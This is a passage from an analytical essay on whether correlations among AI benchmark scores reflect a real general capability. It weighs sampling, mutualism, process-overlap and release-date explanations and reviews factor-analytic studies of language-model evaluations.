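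Tredoux has a better argument against the model as a description of thinking. Hard problems often need several steps in the right order, and Thomson did not explain how a mind would select the right bonds or coordinate them. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck also raised empirical objections. The model implies that narrow tests should have low loadings because they draw on few elements, but some have high loadings. These criticisms make it less likely that human minds work as Thomson imagined, but they do not affect his point that minds working that way would produce the same correlations.

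Data other than correlations might distinguish a factor model from Thomson's sampling model. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that a factor model restricts more than correlations. With one factor, an AI model's expected scores on ten benchmarks should all follow from a single number, so different AI models should lie along one line in a ten-dimensional space. Thomson's model seems to impose no such limit. Evaluators could apply this test to AI models, since repeated testing would average out most of the random error. But stable skills specific to single benchmarks would also move AI models off the line, so departures from it would not prove Thomson right.

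### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's tests correlate because they overlap. In the mutualism model, each test can measure an entirely separate ability, and the scores correlate because the abilities helped one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations of how to reason, for example, and a child who reasons better can work out the meanings of more new words. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe the growth of ability *i* with an equation from population ecology:

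dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ is its growth rate and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability nears its own limit. The second part adds the help from every other ability. Growth stops when the two parts add up to zero, and rearranging the terms then gives the final level:

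xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability thus ends at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Suppose there are ten abilities whose limits vary independently and by the same amount, and every M is about 0.081. The final levels then correlate at 0.6, and the first component again holds 64% of the variation. There is no single source of differences at the start, but someone with an unusually high limit for one ability ends up slightly better at the other nine too. Van der Maas and colleagues report the general result that equal interactions imply exactly the same table as one factor with equal loadings. The interactions can also be weak, with some missing or even negative, and the tests will still all correlate positively.

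Some evidence suggests that this happens in people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model described the changes better than a model with a general factor did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Neither study raised one ability experimentally to see whether the other followed, so other differences between participants, such as schooling, could have contributed.

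The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that if growth creates the correlations, they should be weak in young children and strengthen later, but the general factor is stable from about age three. He also thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if many separate interactions produced a pattern that one factor fits so well. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise is wrong. The example with equal interactions also weakens his second objection, at least for that case, because the single factor there follows from the equation.

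Realists can also accept the mutualism model and still hold that general capability is a real trait. Guyon, Falissard and Kop (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology*, argue that a stable state that emerges from interacting parts is a real property of a person, even if no separate thing in the brain corresponds to it. General capability could be real in this sense. But the realist reading also requires the trait to cause something, and in the mutualism model the separate abilities already do all the causing.

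In a language model, abilities would have to improve one another during training, since developers normally keep a model's weights fixed once it is in use. If practice at programming improves mathematical reasoning and vice versa, models that start with an advantage in either will tend to end up better at both.

### Bottlenecks that many tests share

Process overlap theory develops Thomson's idea by replacing his unspecified bonds with processes that psychologists have studied in experiments. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, propose that each test requires some processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, which control attention and keep a goal in mind. Scores on different tests correlate because the tests require partly overlapping sets of executive processes, which recur across tests more often than the specific ones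 do.

According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, the theory also holds that a strong process can make up for a weak one within the same subject, but that no executive process can make up for another. Suppose a task needs two executive processes, which work 90% and 50% of the time, independently of each other. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Perfecting the stronger process raises it only to 50%, while improving the weaker one to 90% raises it to 81%. A weak executive process therefore limits performance on every task that needs it. An AI model that loses track of long plans might similarly do badly at programming, office work and hacking exercises, however much it knows about each.

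Kovacs and Conway's main evidence against a single general ability comes from brain injuries. Damage to one area can impair someone's verbal ability but not their spatial ability, and damage to another can do the reverse. If people used one general ability for both kinds of test, damage to it should impair both. They also cite the uneven rise in IQ scores between generations. Scores on some reasoning tests have risen by as much as 15 points a generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic have risen by only two or three points in half a century.

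A realist can answer that injuries and historical trends affect specific abilities but not *g*. Kovacs and Conway accept that this might explain some of their evidence but find it hard to reconcile with the evidence from injuries. Jensen's version of realism avoids part of the problem, because he denied that *g* is a mental process. He took it to be something like the speed of mental operations, which could improve every process without being one itself. Kovacs and Conway reply that one of the most promising candidates, the condition of the brain's white matter, explains only about 10% of the variation in *g*. For realists about AI, a model's size is an obvious candidate of the same kind, since a larger network might be better at everything it learns.

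Realists can also welcome the theory, as the reply *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) does in its title. If a handful of executive processes produces most of the correlation, a realist may reasonably say that researchers have found what *g* consists of. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway instead develop a proposal to treat IQ as a formative index of those processes. The difference is substantive because two people with the same IQ could have different weak processes and so fail at different tasks.

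### Causes that lie outside the models

All these explanations place the cause inside the person or model. Correlations between AI benchmark scores could also come from how companies build models, a cause with no close equivalent in intelligence research. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that AI models are not independent draws from a natural population. Developers design each one to improve on earlier ones, train most of them on overlapping internet text, and work to raise scores on known benchmarks. He distinguishes a mechanistic general factor, which would come from a shared way of drawing inferences, from a statistical one, which could come from shared data or the steady improvement of newer models.

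Shared training data produce correlations between subjects when models differ in how much of the data they have absorbed. If every model had learned the same things from the same text, the text could not explain why some models score higher than others. A developer that collects twice as many web pages will usually get more chemistry, law and computer code together, so its model may improve in all three subjects even if learning one does nothing for the others. In this example, the pages correspond to Thomson's elements.

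Developers can also improve many abilities at once on purpose. A company with a large budget might hire one team to write mathematics problems for training, another to build programming exercises and a third to improve image recognition. A company with a small budget might do less of all three. Scores in the three areas would then correlate across companies, even if work in one area did nothing to improve the others. The scores would have a common cause, but it would be the company's budget rather than a trait of its models.

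Time can have the same effect. Suppose abilities are unrelated but all improve from year to year, and let T be a model's release date, rescaled to have a variance of 1. If date explains a share s of the variance in every score, then each standardised score is

zᵢ = √s · T + √(1 − s) · eᵢ

where the remainders eᵢ have a variance of 1 and are independent of the date and of one another. When an analyst multiplies two such scores and averages over models, every term containing a remainder averages to zero. This leaves √s × √s, so the scores correlate at s. If date explains 60% of the variance, all the benchmarks correlate at 0.6, their loadings on the common factor are 0.775 and the first component of ten benchmarks again holds 64% of the variation. The factor in this case is the calendar.

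For example, suppose models come out evenly over four years, average scores rise by ten points a year on every benchmark, and models with the same release date typically differ from their average by 9.4 points. Date then explains 60% of the variance. If an analyst keeps only the models released within a single year, date explains about 9%, the correlations fall to 0.09, and the first component of ten benchmarks holds about 18% of the variation. These drops come entirely from narrowing the range of release dates. A high correlation across several years of AI models is therefore weak evidence of a shared trait until someone has checked how much of it follows release dates.

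However, if general capability exists and developers have been raising it every year, much of its variation will also follow release dates. Adjusting for dates would then remove some of that variation along with any coincidental trends. Strong correlations that remain after the adjustment count against the explanation based purely on dates, but weak ones would not show that general capability doesn't exist.

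### The Claude component in Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written by Greg Burnham after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, examines the scores behind the ECI. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing, so he estimated each from the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight. Filling gaps this way may have made the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are, because the estimates repeat patterns already common in the data.

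The first principal component accounted for about half the variation. Burnham lists the 12 benchmarks that made up 80% of its total weight. Their weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The component was therefore close to an average of the scores. If many benchmarks contribute about equally, a component that accounts for half the variation implies an average correlation of a little under 0.5. By the derivation above, release dates could produce all of that correlation if they explained about half the variance in each benchmark.

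To judge whether the other components meant anything, Burnham compared them with the components of randomly generated tables of the same shape. The second was only slightly larger than chance would produce, and the rest looked like noise. These were the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Complete office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
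| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build automated factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict how objects in a picture will move | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham at first described models that score high on this dimension as good at tasks that require a series of actions, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, ranging from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Lee's later figures show a similar difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

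The component is weak statistical evidence, as Burnham says, but he takes it seriously because it matches the general understanding of Anthropic's priorities. The company concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. That suggests a limit to how far improvement in one area spreads to others.

### Deep and contingent worlds

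Burnham describes two worlds that could explain the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes completely different work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

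AI's history contains examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Language models later learned to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text, and this alone made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks. The general factor in the deep world would be close to the realist's single trait. The contingent world resembles the example of the company with several teams, and its general factor would mostly measure how much effort developers had made and when.

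Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds because developers usually release models that are better at mathematics, programming and science at once, so the scores rise together whether or not the abilities are connected. The Claude component is evidence against only the strictest version of the deep world, in which models could differ only in the one ability. Realists about human intelligence have long accepted narrower abilities alongside *g*, and a realist about AI can do the same. Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence for the contingent world, since they would have less reason to pay for it if one ability improved everything. But he adds that such training might still improve performance on other tasks.

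In the contingent world, progress in one area would do little to help another, so capabilities could all keep improving only while developers have the resources to work on each of them. In the deep world, a developer could stop working on most subjects and still expect its models to improve in them.

Each cause in the table below makes ten tests correlate at 0.6. An experimenter could tell the causes apart by changing one thing and holding everything else constant, because the results would differ.

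| Cause | What gives a correlation of 0.6 | Effect of one change |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | A loading of 0.775 on each test | Raising the trait raises all ten scores |
| Sampled elements | Each test draws on 60% of the elements | Raising one element raises about six scores |
| Mutual growth | Each ability helps every other with a strength of 0.081 | Raising one ability's limit by 1 raises that ability by 1.20 and each of the others by 0.28 |
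| Release dates | Date explains 60% of the variance in each score | Raising one ability raises one score |

A developer could train a model further on one subject and see which other scores change. If only one score rose, the gain might reflect just a specific skill, as in the earlier Cybench example, so it would not rule out a general trait. If all ten rose, the result would fit either one trait or mutual growth, and the experimenter would need to look at the size of each gain to choose between them.

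Unusual tasks are another way to tell the worlds apart. In the deep world, where one trait with loadings of 0.775 causes all the scores, a model's average on the ten tests should correlate at 0.75 with its score on an eleventh test that has the same loading, even if no developer has trained for it. In the contingent world, where abilities are separate, the expected correlation is zero if developers have neglected the eleventh test. If that test were a difficult laboratory procedure, the average would be a good guide to which models can help with it only in the deep world.

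Burnham proposes a test of this kind, using a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions the models have not seen. He notes that outsiders do not know what developers put in their training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. He also notes that benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention, which would give a misleading picture of how often scores on new tasks track the general score. In addition, a test on which nearly every model scores zero cannot correlate with anything.

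Even a strong correlation on an unusual task could have more than one explanation. The task might draw on elements that ordinary benchmarks also use, such as reading long instructions or checking an answer. Thomson's model would then predict the correlation just as well as a single trait would. The result would be evidence against the contingent world, but it would not establish the deep one.

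## What correlations among AI benchmark scores show

Correlations among benchmark scores cannot show what causes them, but a general score would be of little use to instrumentalists or realists if the scores were not correlated. Since 2023, researchers have measured these correlations in several samples of language models and found them mostly positive and fairly strong, but the number of factors they report ranges from one to eight.

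### Two early analyses

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The newest models dated from early 2023. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. Summarising articles and answering questions about a passage loaded mainly on a factor they called comprehension. Mathematics and pattern-finding tasks loaded on reasoning, and predicting the next words of a text loaded on language modelling.

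They concluded that language models have several distinct capabilities, but these were not independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. A general factor above the three, with loadings of 1.0 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling, would reproduce these correlations almost exactly. Finding three factors therefore does not rule out a general one, though the close fit is not evidence for one either, because a single factor can reproduce most sets of three positive correlations.

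The statistical fit was poor with so few models, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, although a Bayesian analysis sorted the tasks into much the same groups. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT account for 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores. Both scored more than three standard deviations above the average, and no other model scored much more than one above it. Both had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests. Across the sample, instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, so mixing tuned and untuned models may have helped to separate these two factors.

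Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Many were slight variations on one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge.

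All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73. The four abilities did not separate as the human theory implies, and the statistical model that assumed them produced impossible negative variances. A model with a single factor did not fit well either. Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor that affects all 12 tests, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of people.

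Part of this difference probably comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were close to one test counted three times. Long tests also contain less random error, which allows higher correlations. The mean correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the 0.45–0.50 usual for people.

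Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac had earlier defined intelligence as a capacity to complete *novel* tasks. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but its makers had designed it for that quiz, and the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that its victory did not demonstrate intelligence. A similar doubt applies to language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and may score well because they have absorbed relevant material, not because they can solve new problems. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac decided in favour of achievement, but they leave the question open. If the factor reflects achievement, the shared-data explanation in the previous section would fit it well.

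### How much of the factor is model size

Larger models do better on most tests, so differences in size could also produce a general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) measures how much of the correlation between scores these size differences explain. It uses 4,395 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The scores come from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects.

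The mean correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each task's scores from model size and subtracted the predictions, which lowered the mean correlation to 0.48. If size explained the same share *s* of the variation in every score, the remaining correlation would be (0.64 − s)/(1 − s), which equals 0.48 when *s* is about 0.31. That is consistent with the individual tasks, where size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation. Size therefore contributes to the general factor, but most of the correlation remains after removing its effect.

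Kearns regards a factor that follows model size as a proxy for size, not a real capability. A realist need not accept this, because size may be one of the causes of general capability. If it is, adjusting for size would remove part of the capability being measured, as adjusting for release dates might.

In an ordinary factor analysis of these scores, one of five factors accounted for 72% of the variation that the five explained together. Kearns proposes an alternative, the structured capabilities model, which treats an AI model's size as a cause of each capability. It also relates capabilities to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of the straight line used in the ordinary analysis. In this model no single factor dominates, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14%.

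He attributes the improvement to separating size from capability. However, he also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the treatment of size. How general capability looks can therefore depend on the curve assumed to relate capability to scores. The ECI also uses an S-shaped curve, but its equation allows only one capability, so it could not reveal a similar split.

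Kearns also tested whether the capabilities in his model generalise to new tasks. He left out one task at a time and estimated each AI model's capabilities from the other 18. From the weakest 80% of AI models on the omitted task, he estimated how those capabilities relate to scores on it, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for one based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. His method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One task, which involves working out when someone could have done something, accounts for about 70% of the average gain. Scores on other tasks were therefore more informative than size, but the test does not establish that the capabilities in his model generalise better than principal components.

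### One general factor, eight skills or both

Other recent analyses appear to contradict one another. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills. These include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, precision and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that look alike often fell under different skills. For example, GPQA's science questions loaded on graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA's questions loaded on long-document comprehension, apparently because the model has to find the answers in supplied text.

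The eight skills that Maimon and colleagues identify are weaker evidence against a general factor than they seem. Their analysis required the factors to be uncorrelated. Analysts who do this usually also rotate the factors, recombining them so that each task loads heavily on as few as possible. Rotation does not change how well the factors reproduce the correlations, but it spreads any general factor across the others. Maimon and colleagues also chose eight factors to balance statistical support with ease of interpretation, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number. The skill profiles can still be useful, since two models with almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had quite different strengths.

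Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They suspected that such benchmarks miss basic abilities, so they adapted three tests psychologists use with people. In one, the model must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it could rule out. The new tests correlated positively with standard benchmarks but also measured something different. On the hard version of the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it received only images and 0.99 when text accompanied them. Newer models may have closed this gap, but the example shows how a single factor can describe a set of benchmarks well while leaving out a weakness those benchmarks rarely expose.

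The most direct comparison of possible structures comes from Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*. They used more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. Their method was confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies which factors affect which questions and then checks how well the resulting correlations match the data. They compared six structures:

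| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate factors | Each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability explains all correlations | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general factor affects six benchmark abilities, which affect the answers | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six distinct abilities correlate with one another | 0.05 | 0.73 |
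| General and specific factors | A general factor and six unrelated specific factors all affect the answers | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General and correlated specific factors | As above, but the specific factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Lower misfit is better, and by convention a value of 0.06 or less is excellent. The prediction column shows how likely a structure is to assign a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The most flexible structure had the lowest misfit but predicted poorly, probably because it had adjusted to quirks of the data used to fit it.

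Hardy and colleagues adopt the structure with a general factor and unrelated specific factors, which also had the smallest average prediction error. Separate factors fit worst but predicted almost as well, probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict its next one. Prediction within familiar benchmarks therefore gives an instrumentalist little reason to prefer a general factor, whose value has to come from predicting across benchmarks.

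In all six structures, some questions remained correlated after Hardy and colleagues had allowed for every factor. Two questions might share an answer format, for example, so that a model that mishandles the format gets both wrong. Such links inflate correlations within a benchmark without reflecting the ability it is supposed to measure. Hardy and colleagues also found that information about who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. They caution that this category mixes several things, including undocumented training methods.

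### Why the number of factors varies

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules analysts use to decide how many factors to keep. Suppose six tests fall into two groups of three, with correlations of 0.7 between tests in the same group and 0.5 between tests in different groups. The first principal component accounts for 65% of the variance, the second for 15% and the other four for 5% each.

The same table gives different numbers of components or factors depending on the criterion used. Under Kaiser's rule, an analyst keeps only components that account for more variation than a single test does. Each of the six tests accounts for 16.7% of the total, so only the first component qualifies. Accounting for 85% of the variation takes three components. The simplest factor model that reproduces the correlations exactly has two factors.

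Two other common methods depend more on the data at hand. Parallel analysis, which resembles Burnham's check on Epoch AI's data, keeps only factors stronger than those in random tables of the same size. The Hull method looks for the point after which adding factors improves the fit only slightly. The studies with a clear account of this choice made it in different ways:

| Study | Models | Tests | How they chose the structure | Result |
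|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Parallel analysis suggested one factor, which fitted poorly, so they added a narrower one | One general and one narrower factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | Five factors, or six with size removed |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and a threshold of 85% of the variation | Eight uncorrelated factors |
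| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from six benchmarks | Comparison of six specified structures | One general and six specific factors |

The number of models strongly affects parallel analysis. In a random table with 29 models and 27 tests, the largest component typically accounts for as much variation as 3.5 tests. With 4,395 models and 19 tests, it accounts for only about as much as 1.1 tests. A real factor that accounts for as much variation as two tests would therefore look like noise in a sample the size of Burnell's but stand out in one the size of Kearns's. This is one reason a larger sample can yield more factors even if the models' abilities have the same structure.

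Large samples from the leaderboard contain less information than their size suggests because, as Hardy and colleagues note, many entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. These entries are not independent observations, so a factor that reflects differences between a few model families could be mistaken for a general feature of AI. Ilić and Gignac tried to limit this problem by removing near-duplicates, and they got similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models.

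The results depend on the kinds of models included as well as their number. A wide range of model sizes or release dates will usually strengthen the general factor. The Claude component in Burnham's analysis might have been too weak to notice if every model had come from one developer.

The choice of benchmarks affects the result in a similar way. Burnell and colleagues point out that any factor analysis depends on the tasks that go into it. An analyst can find a language-modelling factor only if the tests include language modelling, as theirs did. Kearns found his five factors among tasks that the leaderboard combines into a single BIG-Bench Hard score, so what looks like one ability in a table of benchmarks can split into several when an analyst examines the individual tasks.

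This is a problem for a realist, because the existence of a trait should not depend on an analyst's threshold. The realist can answer that a trait may exist even if an insensitive method fails to detect it. That is fair, but the realist then has to say in advance which structure the trait implies. Ilić and Gignac did so with four abilities borrowed from human psychology, and the data did not support them. The problem matters less to an instrumentalist, because a forecaster can use one factor for a broad comparison and eight to choose a model for a particular job.

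### Whether the general factor has weakened

A factor that describes one generation of models may not describe the next. Krakauer assembled scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. To look for changes over time, he divided the models into four periods and calculated the first principal component within each, using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming exercises). The last column below gives the approximate average share of variance that this component would explain if the scores were unrelated, given the same number of models.

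| Period | Models | First component | Expected from unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | About 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | About half |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | About half |
| From September 2024 through 2025 | 4 | 64% | About 60% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign of growing specialisation. The fall coincided with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which were much better at hard mathematics but had improved less on tests of general knowledge. But the last period contains only four models, and Krakauer calls his results provisional.

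With standardised scores, four models can differ in only three independent ways, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation. On average it accounts for about 60% even when the benchmarks are unrelated. A share of 64% could therefore reflect a much weaker general factor, but with so few models it could also arise by chance when the factor is strong. The drop to 80% rests on better data, but that period lasted about six months and the one before it about a year. A narrower range of release dates would by itself weaken the correlations, and so would scores close to a benchmark's maximum.

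When Krakauer instead added models one by one in order of release, keeping all the earlier ones, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance. This is consistent with the figures for separate periods, because combining several years of progress strengthens the correlations. The general factor is therefore powerful for comparing models across several years, but it may be much less helpful to a buyer choosing between this month's models.

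Krakauer also adjusted for release date, using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the four above and GPQA Diamond. A linear trend over time explained 47% to 72% of the variation in each benchmark. After he subtracted this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the mean correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71. The sample is small and progress may not be linear, but the result counts against the view that the general factor only reflects when models were released.

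Krakauer's evidence of specialisation from removing the first component is less convincing. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and he concluded that the general factor had been hiding trade-offs between abilities. But the calculation makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. The first component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average. A model's five remainders must then add up to about zero, so a high value on one benchmark has to go with low values elsewhere. If the remainders have equal variance, their mean correlation must be −1/4, which is very close to his result.

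The positive correlations that remained are more interesting because they go against this tendency. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer reads these pairs as signs of separate abilities for hard reasoning and routine execution. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the 2023–24 period to 0.13 in the next. With seven or eight models in each period, it is hard to tell whether the abilities became less related or the estimates are unstable.

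### What each reading gains

An instrumentalist can read these studies as evidence that a general score is a fairly stable summary. In Krakauer's four-benchmark set, the weight of each benchmark stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 as he added new models. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistently performance rises with model size across benchmarks, contributors and types of model. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency, the result was 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores and 0.97 for the general factor. This gives forecasters a good reason to use the factor when predicting what larger models will be able to do.

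That stability holds for a limited range of tests and models. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, the weights began to shift, and adding one model, DeepSeek V3, changed them more than any other addition had. The largest samples come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its benchmarks did not cover newer reasoning abilities or the ability to carry out tasks over many steps. So the best evidence for a stable factor comes from models much weaker than today's and from tests that developers no longer find difficult.

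Realists need benchmark scores to correlate positively because they claim that a general trait affects all the tests. A single trait would have been hard to defend if the correlations had been near zero, or had disappeared after researchers adjusted for model size or release date. The correlations remained after each adjustment, so neither size nor release date alone explains them. However, none of these studies adjusted the same scores for both at once, and neither adjustment accounts for shared training data, large development budgets, or abilities that help one another during training. Even strong correlations are therefore not enough to establish that the trait exists.

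Burnell and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use a model's broad abilities to predict its performance on an untested task, provided they know which abilities the task requires. Factor analysis can identify those abilities only for tasks that many models have already attempted. For a new task, forecasters have to guess from its resemblance to old ones, and the example of GPQA and TriviaQA suggests that apparent resemblance can be misleading.

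## How well a general score predicts results it was not fitted to

Instrumentalists can leave the number of factors open if a general score predicts results outside the data used to calculate it. Most of the evidence concerns the easier predictions of this kind, such as filling one gap in the record of a model that has already taken a dozen tests. That is fairly easy because the evaluator can see how other models did on the missing test. Predicting how a new kind of model will do on a new kind of test is much harder, and this is where forecasters would most like a reliable score.

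### Fitting old scores and predicting new ones

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate a capability for each of 179 models and a difficulty and slope for each of 38 benchmarks. Fixing the scale's zero point and unit leaves 253 free parameters, about one for every five scores, so the fit should reproduce those scores fairly well even if the scale has little predictive value.

R², the usual measure of accuracy, is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40, but each score had been used to fit the parameters that then predicted it.

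In an appendix, Ho and colleagues report a tenfold cross-validation. In this procedure, an analyst divides the scores into ten parts, fits the scale to nine of them and predicts the tenth, then repeats this for each of the other parts. They give an R² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.0098, without saying whether these figures describe fitted or held-out scores. Another number in the same table helps to settle the matter. Statisticians usually calculate the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, as

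n × ln(mean squared error) + 2k

where n is the number of scores and k is the number of adjustable quantities. With 1,324 scores and 253 quantities, the reported value of −6,490 implies a mean squared error of 0.0051 on the fitted scores. The published 0.0098 is almost twice as large, so it probably comes from held-out scores. Taking square roots, the typical error is about 7 percentage points on scores used in the fit and 10 on scores left out of it.

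An error of 10 points is small compared with the spread of scores in the table, which typically lie about 27 points from the overall average, but it is too large for the predictions to separate models of similar strength. The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general score implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

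The held-out figure comes from a fairly easy prediction task. When an analyst removes one model's score on a benchmark, they can still estimate the benchmark's difficulty from other models' scores. If no model has taken the benchmark, the forecaster has no estimate of its difficulty or slope, so the equation gives no prediction.

### Predicting METR's time horizons

A stronger test is to predict a measure that was not used in the fit. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of software tasks. They randomly chose about 60% of the models in METR's data, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85.

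They then repeated the exercise with single benchmarks in place of the general score. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data. Among the other 18, the median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified had a negative R² even though it also tests software skills. Six benchmarks beat the general score, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six had more than 13 models, about half the number available for the general score. With so few points, a very high R² can easily be luck.

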